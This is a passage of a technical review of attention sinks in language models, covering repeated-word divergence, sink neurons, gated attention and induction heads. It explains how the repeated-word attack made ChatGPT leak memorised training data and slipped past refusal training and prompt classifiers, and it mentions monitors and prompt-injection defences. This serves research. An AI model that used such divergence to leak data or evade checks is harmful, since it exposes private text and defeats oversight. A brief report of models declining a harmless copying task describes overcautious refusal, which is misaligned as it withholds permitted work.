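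Suppose the beginning has 20 tokens and all attention scores are equal. After 20 repeats, the beginning gets 20/40 of the attention, or 50%. After 980 repeats, it gets 20/1,000, or 2%. This dilution follows from the softmax formula. Usually the lost attention goes to a varied mixture of other tokens, but here it all goes to copies of one token, so the output converges to a particular vector.

Assuming equal scores favours fast convergence, because the heads in Llama 2's first layer favour tokens other than the current one. If each token at the beginning scores 3 points higher than a repeat, it gets e³, or about 20, times as much attention. The beginning then still holds 29% of the attention after 980 repeats, and its share falls to 2% only after nearly 20,000. The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit, but not within the length of text a model can read.

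Yona and colleagues compared the first attention layer's output for a word alone with its output for the last copy of that word in a long run of repeats after a short beginning. For four different words in Llama 2, the two outputs came visibly closer within 500 repeats. False sinks took about 450 repeats to appear in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Differences of this size are unsurprising because the required number of repeats grows exponentially with the score gap. Increasing the gap by 2.2 points multiplies that number by nine.

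The theorem also applies only to a simplified transformer whose equations leave out normalisation, though Yona's group consider this unlikely to change the conclusion. In addition, the theorem predicts a smooth convergence, in proportion to 1/n, whereas ChatGPT's sibling model stopped repeating quite suddenly. The sink mechanism might account for the suddenness, since the early block that creates massive activations responds to the square of a token's alignment with the spike direction. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this in that model.

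### Tests in other models

In the theorem, a repeated word is a special case of a token whose attention output contains only one value vector. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the general case in five open models from 2023 and 2024.

In the first experiment, they took ordinary text without a start token and forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, much as Li and colleagues had done at position 10. They then measured the share of heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention on average. This share rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B.

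The second experiment is closer to repeated-word divergence because it changes only the input. Kiya and colleagues gave the models 64 copies of a single token with nothing before them. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When they replaced one of the first three tokens with a different one, the activations stayed large up to that point and subsided for the rest of the text, so repetition alone is not enough to cause them. According to the theorem, the different token should stop preventing them in a longer run, but the experiment used only 64 tokens.

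The pattern was consistent in three of the five models. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B, it was weaker and depended on the choice of tokens.

These results partly address a limitation that Yona and colleagues state, that the behaviour they found in the first attention layer was unique to Llama 2. The heads that favour other tokens may be peculiar to that model. But the more general principle, that an early layer amplifies tokens whose attention output is unmixed, has held up to some degree in several model families.

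In Llama 2, however, some words produced no false sinks even after a very long run of repetitions. According to the theorem, a repeated word comes to look like the same word in first position, where almost every token becomes a sink, so these exceptions need another explanation. Convergence may be slow for these words, but Yona's group conclude only that other factors must be involved.

### What the sink neurons do

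To find the sink neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked the neurons in the relevant layer by how much each one added to the start token's vector. They then set the output of the top candidates to zero and gave Llama 2 an input with 1,200 repeats. The very large vectors at the start token and the repeats shrank. Ablating one or two neurons in each model also worked in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

This is good evidence that the false sinks and the ordinary one come from the same neurons. It is weaker evidence about why the model stops repeating the word, because the experiment measured the length of vectors and not whether the repetition continued. The selection method also favours a positive result, since neurons counted as sink neurons only if switching them off reduced the large vectors.

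In the middle layers, repeated tokens received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. Yona's group say that this disrupts the model's processing and leads to divergence, but they do not trace how. One might instead expect a model that attends heavily to hundreds of copies of a word to write that word again.

If a repeat that has become a sink behaves like an ordinary sink, it would carry very little information about which word it is, because a massive activation drowns out the rest of its vector. The model predicts the next token from the last repeat, whose vector would then resemble that of a token at the very start of a text, where almost anything can follow. This explanation agrees with the drift towards the start token that Nasr's group measured in Llama 7B. Activation patching could test it by copying the vectors of non-sink repeats into a diverging run and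 checking whether the model starts repeating again.

### A repair, and what it costs

Yona and colleagues came closest to a behavioural test with their repair. It records the sink neuron's activity at the prompt's second token, where the level is usually ordinary, and uses that value at every later position in both the prompt and the generated text. The first token keeps its sink, and no later token can get one through this neuron.

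The paper shows sample outputs in which the repair helps against divergence, but it does not report how often the model diverges with and without the repair. The effect on other abilities is better documented, and the table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on five standard tests.

| Test | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
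| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona's group call the changes negligible, which seems fair for the two Llama models, apart from the drop of 1.83 points on TruthfulQA. Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, by 0.68 points on average, which looks more like a small real decline than noise. All five tests use short texts, so they are weak evidence about long documents, where full stops and newlines can become sinks that the repair might also remove.

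The paper acknowledges a more basic limitation of the repair, which prevents false sinks but does not change the attention formula. In the example with equal scores, the share of attention on the beginning of the prompt still falls from 50% to 2%, whatever the sink neuron does. A repaired model should therefore follow its instruction for longer, but a long enough run of repetition would still leave the instruction with too little attention to be followed.

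Yona's group found that some inputs without any exact repetition also activate the sink neurons. An input filter that looks for repeats would miss these, which gives the repair one clear advantage. A monitor could instead read the sink neurons' activity at every position after the first and raise an alarm when it is high at many positions at once. The paper does not test this kind of monitor, which would need access to the model's internals. Someone would also have to check how often ordinary punctuation sets it off.

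### Why training data came out

None of this explains the leak, which Yona and colleagues list as an open problem. They suggest that other models leak too, and give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. But the output in that example only loosely paraphrases a web page about 3D printing, so it wouldn't count as a leak under the 2023 study's standard, which requires 50 tokens in a row to match the source exactly.

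Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had leaked and prompted it with the beginning of each. It produced the next 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases, while its sibling model without conversational tuning did so in 75%. The passages evidently came from the original training on web text, and the later chat training had made them hard to reach without removing them.

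If so, anything that disables the chat behaviour should release memorised text, with or without attention sinks. The 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned the chat model to continue a text instead of answering it, then prompted it with short, ordinary snippets rather than a repeated word. Up to 24% of its outputs contained memorised passages.

The sink mechanism probably explains how ChatGPT departed from its usual behaviour, if its internals resemble Llama's, but something else explains what it wrote afterwards. The 2023 study suggests that OpenAI may have trained the model on the same texts many times, which increases memorisation. That would also explain why the open models diverged so readily but leaked so little. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not said how it trained the model.

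### A lost instruction

When a chat model answers a harmful request that it should have refused, the request still determines the reply, but the step that should have produced a refusal fails. In repeated-word divergence, the request stops mattering, and what the model writes next does not answer anything. In the theorem, the influence of everything before the run fades, including the instruction to repeat the word and any instructions from the developer.

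Training a model to refuse more firmly would do little to defend against this, because asking for a repeated word is harmless and the model doesn't refuse it in the first place. A classifier that checks prompts for harmful requests would also miss it, although one that checks outputs could still catch leaked personal data. Once the model stops following the instruction, the user has little control over what it produces. The passages that ChatGPT leaked were mostly a random assortment of web text.

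Neither research group measured the refusal direction during divergence. Their results therefore provide no evidence that attention sinks lower it.

This mechanism explains only some of the failures that involve repeated words. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models how often a word occurred in a list of ten identical words. Three gave a wrong number every time. Their attention was spread over the list about as evenly as in the two models that counted correctly, so a collapse of attention is an unlikely cause. Linear probes could read the correct count from the residual stream of the failing models, even at the layer where the wrong answer took over. In each of them, a feed-forward block at 85 to 93% of the network's depth replaced the right number with the wrong one, and switching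 that block off changed the answer. The models therefore still had the instruction and the information they needed when the error arose. Ten repeats are also far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that produced false sinks after an instruction.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published test of the sink explanation on a model released in 2025 or 2026. What exists is evidence about behaviour. In July 2025 Chroma, a company that makes a database for retrieving text, asked models from the GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families to copy between 25 and 10,000 repeats of a word or phrase, with one different word somewhere among them. (Chroma's product helps customers keep their prompts short, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble.)

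All the models got worse as the text grew longer, but in different ways. Several Gemini models inserted words that were not in the input, typically starting at 500 to 750 words. One output from Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into what looked like part of a web address for a news story. Qwen3-8B drifted off task at around 5,000 words, and once wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. Other models repeated the word until they reached their output limit, which resembles a loop more than divergence. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 declined the task in 2 to 3% of cases, and Opus 4 once cited the risk of reproducing copyrighted text.

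The drift in Gemini and Qwen may not have the same cause as the 2023 failure it resembles, since the counting errors show that similar outputs can have different causes. Qwen3-8B would be a good model for testing this. Its weights are public, and Sun and colleagues have already found the layer in which it produces massive activations, so a researcher could suppress those activations and see whether the drift stops. The result might not apply to every recent model. Kiya and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as signs that developers now design models to reduce sinks and massive activations from the start.

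## Models built to do without attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to one, so an ordinary attention head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and it puts that weight on a sink. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* quotes Evan Miller's description of softmax as a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed". In 2023 Miller proposed a small change to the formula that allows abstention, and several large models now use something similar. These models could be used to test whether sinks cause repeated-word divergence or lost refusals. If sinks do, models without them should show less of either.

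### Three ways to let a head do nothing

Miller's change adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

weight on token j = e^(score of j) / (1 + sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

The 1 in the softmax denominator acts like an extra token whose score is always 0 and whose value vector is zero. If every real token scores far below 0, most of the weight goes to the extra token and the head's output is close to zero.

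OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, use a learned number s for each head in place of Miller's fixed term:

weight on token j = e^(score of j) / (e^s + sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

With s = 0 this is Miller's formula. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the extra term lets a head give no attention to any token.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left the softmax alone and multiplied the head's output by a gate:

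gated output = σ(xW) × (head's output)

Here x is the current token's normalised residual stream, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate can be a single number for the whole head or a separate number for each coordinate of the head's output.

Suppose the head from the earlier example, with scores of 4, 1 and 1, should contribute almost nothing. Lowering all three scores by 8, to −4, −7 and −7, would change nothing in ordinary softmax. Under Miller's formula, the exponentials of the lowered scores add up to 0.02 against the extra 1 in the denominator, so the three tokens together get about 2% of the weight. A learned sink value of 8 gives the same result with the original scores, because their exponentials add up to 60 and e⁸ is 2,981. A gate leaves the softmax weights as they were and multiplies the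 head's output by σ(−3.9), which is about 0.02.

The three numbers agree for a reason. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that an ordinary sink is already a gate. If the sink's value vector is zero, then

head's output = (1 − weight on the sink) × (weighted average of the other tokens' values)

The first factor equals σ(L − the sink's score), where L is the log of the sum of the exponentials of the other tokens' scores. In the example, L is log 60, or about 4.1, so a first token that scored 8 would give σ(4.1 − 8) = σ(−3.9), the same as before.

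The equation requires a value vector near zero. Fu and colleagues found that first tokens in several ordinary language models have such a vector, and that setting it to exactly zero barely affected performance. Fesser and colleagues ran a similar test only in vision transformers, so Fu and colleagues' result is useful support for the idle-head account in language models. A minority of heads could still use the first token to broadcast information.

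### What gates do to sinks

If sinks are makeshift gates, a model with real gates shouldn't need them, provided those gates can do the same job. Sun and colleagues tested eight kinds of gate in their seven-billion-parameter models, using the same measures as in their other experiments.

| Gate | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
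| Set by the current token's vector, one per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Set by the current token's vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Set by the current token's vector, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, one per coordinate | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Fixed, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Fixed, one for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Set by position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
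| Set by the token's embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Gates that respond to the current token's vector nearly eliminated sinks without increasing perplexity, as long as each head had its own gate. A single gate shared by all heads can only turn them off together, so a head with nothing useful to add still needs a sink whenever another head's output is needed. Fixed gates halved the largest activation but left the sinks. The gate in the last row, which receives the current word but not the text before it, removed about a third of the sinks, so the word alone is apparently sometimes enough to determine whether a head should be turned off.

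Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, found the same pattern in larger models. Their main comparison used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters. These models run only some of their feed-forward units for each token, so about 2.5 billion parameters are active at a time. Adding a gate for each coordinate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. (Sun and colleagues' 46.0% is a different measure, and its closeness to 46.7% is a coincidence.) The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94.

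In one of their variants, they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could reduce a head's output by at most half. The first token still received 45.1% of the attention. Heads evidently keep their sinks unless the gate can bring their output close to zero.

Both teams trained their models from scratch, so their results don't show that removing sinks from an already trained model is safe. Shi and colleagues, who worked with already trained models, recommend weakening sinks moderately rather than removing them.

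The one clear exception comes from very small models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters and found that gating did not have its published effect. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Heads in models this small may not specialise in the way that makes gates useful, so the result is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

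### Massive activations and gradients

In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) measured how gating affects massive activations during training. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model design, with and without a gate on the same 15 billion tokens, and narrowed the gated version's feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's extra parameters. The largest hidden-state norm (the length of a token's residual-stream vector) peaked across layers at 726.7 without the gate and 186.6 with it. The largest single coordinate was 643.0 without the gate and 157.4 with it. Averaged over layers, the ungated model's largest coordinate grew from 8.7 to 320 during training, while the gated model's never exceeded 69.4.

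The gated model also performed slightly better. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 28.0 instead of 29.5, and its average accuracy on eight reasoning tests was 46.1% instead of 45.0%.

Kim and colleagues connect this to the gradient theory of massive activations, in which gradients from all later tokens accumulate at the sink. A gate multiplies each of those gradients on its way back through the head, so a nearly closed gate blocks most of the gradient even if the attention weight is large. The team took a trained gated model, held its attention weights and incoming gradients fixed, and recomputed the gradient at the first token as if every gate were fully open. The actual gradient was far smaller than the recomputed one in every layer, which shows that gates reduce the gradient at the sink. This test does not directly show that the smaller gradient keeps activations small, but that inference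 agrees with Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Kim and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the next token from each layer of two one-billion-parameter Qwen models. In the ungated model, probes on the layers with massive activations did worse than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. Rescaling each coordinate to a standard range removed most of the gap to the gated model, and training longer with smaller steps removed nearly all of the rest. The layers did contain the information, but a few very large coordinates had made the probes hard to train. A monitor that probes the residual stream of an ordinary model and fails to detect harmful requests might be failing for the same reason.

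### Quality and stability

Qiu and colleagues report that gating lowered their 15-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised its MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8, while training took less than 2% longer. Ungated models with up to 400 million extra parameters reached a perplexity no lower than 5.95, so the gate's own parameters don't explain the gain.

The missing sinks don't fully explain the improvement either. A gate also adds a non-linear step between the value and output matrices, which would otherwise act as one matrix. The gate that could not close left almost all of the attention on the first token, yet it gave nearly half of the full improvement, lowering perplexity to 5.90.

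Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.008 made the ungated version diverge, meaning that its error grew out of control. The gated version trained normally and did slightly better than it had at a lower rate. In a shorter run, extra normalisation also kept the ungated model from diverging at this rate, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments such normalisation left the sinks in place. Stability therefore probably depends more on smaller activations than on the absence of sinks.

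The gated and ungated models differed most on long inputs. Qiu's group took models trained on inputs of 32,000 tokens and extended them to 128,000 by rescaling how they encode position. Before the extension, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5 at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, so sinks evidently did little harm at lengths the models had trained on. After it, they scored 58.8 and 31.7 at 128,000 tokens. The team suggests that the rescaling disturbs the attention pattern that sinks rely on, but offers no rigorous explanation.

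### Which models use these designs

Fu and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as gated models, and gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 as models with learned sink values. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 uses gates in its 24 global attention layers. Its other 69 layers replace softmax attention with a fixed-size running state. Kimi K3's makers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

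OpenAI's model card doesn't compare the learned values with ordinary softmax, so it is unclear what they contributed to gpt-oss. MIT HAN Lab speculates that they made it easier to store most of the weights in about four bits each, because extreme activations usually interfere with this compression.

Learned sink values also seem to leave many first-token sinks in place. Fu and colleagues show attention maps from models of this type with no visible sink, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks and massive activations in gpt-oss-20b, mainly in the middle layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial in which each head had a learned sink value like the one in gpt-oss. It absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left it out of the final model, partly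 for that reason and partly because it added complexity. When Xiao's group trained a small model with Miller's version, the model also still needed several initial tokens to stay stable on long streams of text.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests an explanation. The learned value has no value vector, so a head can use it to do nothing, but must still attend to a real token to add a constant. If this is right, the design replaces idle sinks but not broadcast sinks, and gpt-oss is a poor example of a sink-free model.

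Learned sink values are also diluted in long texts, because they compete with every token. If s is 8 and each token scores 1, the tokens together get 0.1% of the weight when there is only one, 48% when there are 1,000 and 90% when there are 10,000. A head that was inactive on a short text could therefore become active on a long one just because of its length. An ordinary first-token sink has the same problem. A gate sits outside the softmax, so the number of tokens does not directly affect it.

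### The test that nobody has published

Gated models are therefore the better test, but there seems to be no published test of repeated-word divergence on one. The nearest results come from ordinary models. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B and BLOOM read one token repeated many times, the lengths of their internal vectors become almost the same at every position, as if each token were a sink. This extends the internal part of the explanation to a model from 2025, but the result doesn't show whether the model stops repeating. Kiya and colleagues report that when all the tokens are identical, the first one no longer stands out, and no head in their five models gave it more than 30% of its attention. Inserting one different token brought the first-token sink back in 68 to 80% of heads in Llama 2 7B.

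As the repeats accumulate in Llama, the instruction's influence fades and late repeats become sinks. A gated model would separate these two effects. Its sinks should be much weaker, but the instruction's influence should still fade, because a gate depends on the token's own vector and will converge along with it. If the gated model fails after about as many repeats as an otherwise identical model without gates, the fading is probably enough to explain the failure. If it lasts for far more repeats, the sinks contribute to the failure.

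Anyone running this test would need to check that the sinks are gone. Kim and colleagues placed an end-of-text marker halfway through the input. The marker was the strongest sink in 89% of cases in the gated model and 91% in the ungated one, though it drew 5.5% of the attention in the gated model, compared with 19.9% in the ungated one.

None of the papers on these designs compares refusals in otherwise identical models with and without sinks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse and published safety results for it, but there is no otherwise identical model with ordinary softmax to compare it with. *Heads of Security* (2026) comes closest. It adds trainable gates that adjust attention scores to help models, including gpt-oss, resist prompt injection, where text that a model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. The results show that changes to attention can improve robustness, but gpt-oss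 keeps its learned sink values throughout, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of removing sinks.

Fu and colleagues' equation narrows down what a refusal test could find. A sink with a zero value vector scales every other token's contribution to the head's output by the same factor, so it can shrink the output but cannot change the relative weight of different passages. If a safety instruction gets 2% of the attention that doesn't go to the sink, it makes up 2% of the head's output mix, however large the sink is. A gate doesn't change these proportions either, so it would not restore a refusal lost to dilution. Within a layer, sinks of this kind could weaken refusal only by shrinking the output of the heads that produce it, and a gate could do the same.

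Qiu and colleagues released two one-billion-parameter models, one gated and one not, that are suitable for both tests. Kim and colleagues found a largest activation of 378 in the gated model and 17,536 in the other. A researcher could give both models the same repeated words, then train both on the same refusals and compare how they fail. A third model whose gate cannot close would help interpret any difference, because it has the extra non-linear step but keeps its sinks.

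## The circuit that continues a pattern it has already seen

On most text, some attention heads attend mainly to the first token, but they become active when the text starts to repeat. If the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. In a novel that has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", for example, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". Anthropic researchers first described these heads in 2021, in a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. In March 2022 they proposed that induction heads might account for most of what language models learn from their prompts, but later experiments support a narrower claim.

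### Two heads in sequence

An induction head has to find a token based on the one before it. But at the input, a token's vector represents only that token, so a head in an earlier layer must first add information about the preceding token.

In the input "A B C A", preceded by a start token, each letter stands for an arbitrary token. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head makes each token attend to the one before it and copies that previous token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. The vector at B then encodes both that the token is B and that A came before it.

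In the later layer, the induction head computes its query from the last token, A, and its keys from the recorded predecessors. The query matches the key at B because B followed A. The scores in this table are invented, but softmax turns them into weights as usual.

| Token | Recorded predecessor | Score from the last A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | none | 3 | 0.05 |
| A | start token | 0 | 0.002 |
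| B | A | 6 | 0.95 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.002 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.002 |

The head then copies B by adding a vector to the residual stream that raises B's logit. The output matrix produces this vector from B's value vector, which encodes B itself, whereas B's key encodes the token before it.

If the model writes B, the text becomes "A B C A B", and the same steps favour C. An induction head can continue a passage of any length this way, so it is an obvious possible cause of loops in generated text. If the last token had instead been a new one, D, no key would match. The start token would get 83% of the weight in this example, and the head would be idle.

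The circuit applies a rule rather than a memorised list of word pairs, so it works on sequences the model has never seen. It normally needs two layers, because a one-layer model has no earlier head to record which token came before each one. GPT-2 seems to have a second version of the circuit, in which an earlier head finds previous occurrences of the current token and copies their positions, and the induction head attends one position later. This version needs position information in the residual stream, which models such as Llama do not put there.

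### The induction score

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it must raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens make this a clean test because knowledge of language doesn't help predict them.

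Most studies score heads on the first property only. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula for a sequence of N tokens that occurs twice in a row:

score = 1/(N − 1) × (sum, for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1, of the attention from token i to token i − N + 1)

For the sequence "A B C A B C", N is 3 and the sum has two terms: the weight from the second A to the first B, and the weight from the second B to the first C. If these are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is their average, 0.8.

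Heads with high scores are easy to find. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, against about 0.01 for a random head. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) report in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more.

But the score measures a head's attention, not the effect of that attention. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the probability of the token they attend to. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their score is only a proxy and that confirming an induction head would require tracing its mechanism.

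### The case made in 2022

In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Olsson's group measured it as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token of a text and its loss at the 500th. A model that uses context well should predict the later token better.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and offers six lines of evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning. The table gives the paper's own rating of how well each line supports that claim. A dash means the paper gives no rating.

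| Evidence | Small models without feed-forward blocks | Small models with them | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A design that makes induction easier changes when both appear | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
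| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract matching | – | – | Plausibility |
| The weights show how the circuit works | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | – | – | Analogy |

Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (A difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.) Induction heads formed in the same period. Afterwards the models were better at predicting repeated text, but worse where a repetition broke off. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed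 every earlier "Mrs".

Something else could explain why the two appear together. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction possible along with other mechanisms. To test the link, they changed the design so that each key was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

new key at j = σ(α) × (key at j) + (1 − σ(α)) × (key at j − 1)

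This gives a head the identity of the previous token without an earlier layer. One-layer models, which had never developed much in-context learning, now did, and two-layer models developed it sooner. The experiment shows that induction is enough to produce the jump, but large models could also be using other mechanisms.

The strongest evidence comes from ablations, which showed that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward blocks. The group had no ablations for its full-scale models, so the evidence there was limited to timing, resemblance and a few examples. One example was a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that also matched categories. It was given lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on the categories of the words, and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same categories.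 This shows that induction can be approximate, matching similar tokens rather than identical ones, but it does not show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

### The simple account is incomplete

Researchers later tested the two-step account in another small model with two attention layers, using a method called causal scrubbing. The method takes inputs to a component that an explanation treats as unimportant and replaces them with their counterparts from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should not get worse. The researchers first ran the induction heads entirely on unrelated texts, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction tends to help. They then restored only the inputs that each version of the explanation treats as important, and measured how much of the 0.053 increase disappeared.

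| Explanation | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus matching on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account recovers only about a third of the effect. It is weakest on the query, which uses much more than the identity of the current token, probably because the heads match longer stretches of text. For example, the model splits "Dursley" into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". After "D" and "urs", a match on both tokens is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone. The trace of "A B C A" therefore simplifies what the heads do, even in a model this small.

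*Reading Without a Reader* found that ablating the top induction head in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model lowered a measure of copying by 1.41, while ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Removing a whole block is a much cruder intervention than removing one head, but the result suggests that copying in models with feed-forward blocks does not depend on attention alone.

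### When and why induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when the heads appear. With B texts in each update and C tokens in each text,

training tokens before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the number of texts per update raises the required tokens by 55% but cuts the number of updates by 23%. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

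The formula is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which trained on about a million tokens per update in texts of 8,192 tokens. It predicts that their induction heads form after roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but they formed at 1 to 3 billion. Those texts were longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues used, and the learning rate rose for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the heads. The formula's constant probably depends on such training details.

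Induction heads form because text repeats itself. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of 41.7 billion tokens in their training data completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context. A model that learns to copy can therefore improve nearly a third of its predictions.

Aoyama and colleagues separated two properties of repeated pairs. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A. Reliability is the probability that the token B, which followed A before, follows it again. They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, and fitted a boundary above which induction heads form:

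required reliability ≈ 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, B has to follow A again only about 20% of the time if half of all tokens are repeats, but about 89% of the time if one in a hundred is. When B followed A again only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. This makes sense, since a head that copies the wrong continuation nine times out of ten would make predictions worse.

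In text where each token was drawn independently of the one before it, even the highest rates of repetition produced no induction heads, as measured by the attention score. Other measures did show partial copying. Models trained on natural text in pieces of 16 tokens or fewer also never developed the heads, presumably because such short pieces seldom repeat anything.

### Function-vector heads

Olsson's group measured in-context learning as a difference in loss. Researchers more often measure it with few-shot learning, in which the prompt shows several examples of a task and the model has to solve a new case. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". It cannot get that answer by copying, because "Cairo" does not occur in the prompt.

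A different kind of head seems to do most of this work. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate, and adding that summary to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identify them by activation patching. They shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, then replace one head's output with its average over correct prompts:

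function-vector score = P(correct answer, with the head replaced) − P(correct answer, without)

A head with a high function-vector score can partly restore the task by itself. The top 2% of heads by this score, averaged over many tasks, were selected in each of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, none of these heads was also in the top 2% by induction score, and in the other five the overlap was only 5 to 15%. The two scores were still related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads. In most models, a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

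Because of that relation, ablating the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which carry task summaries, and few-shot accuracy may fall because of their loss instead. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they repeated the test but spared every head in the top 2% by function-vector score, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as it did with random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the effects of these two ablations grew with model size.

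The order was reversed for the loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads harmed it more than ablating function-vector heads did, though this was less clear in larger models. So Olsson and colleagues had evidence about a real ability, but not the one most people mean by in-context learning.

### Evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot tasks

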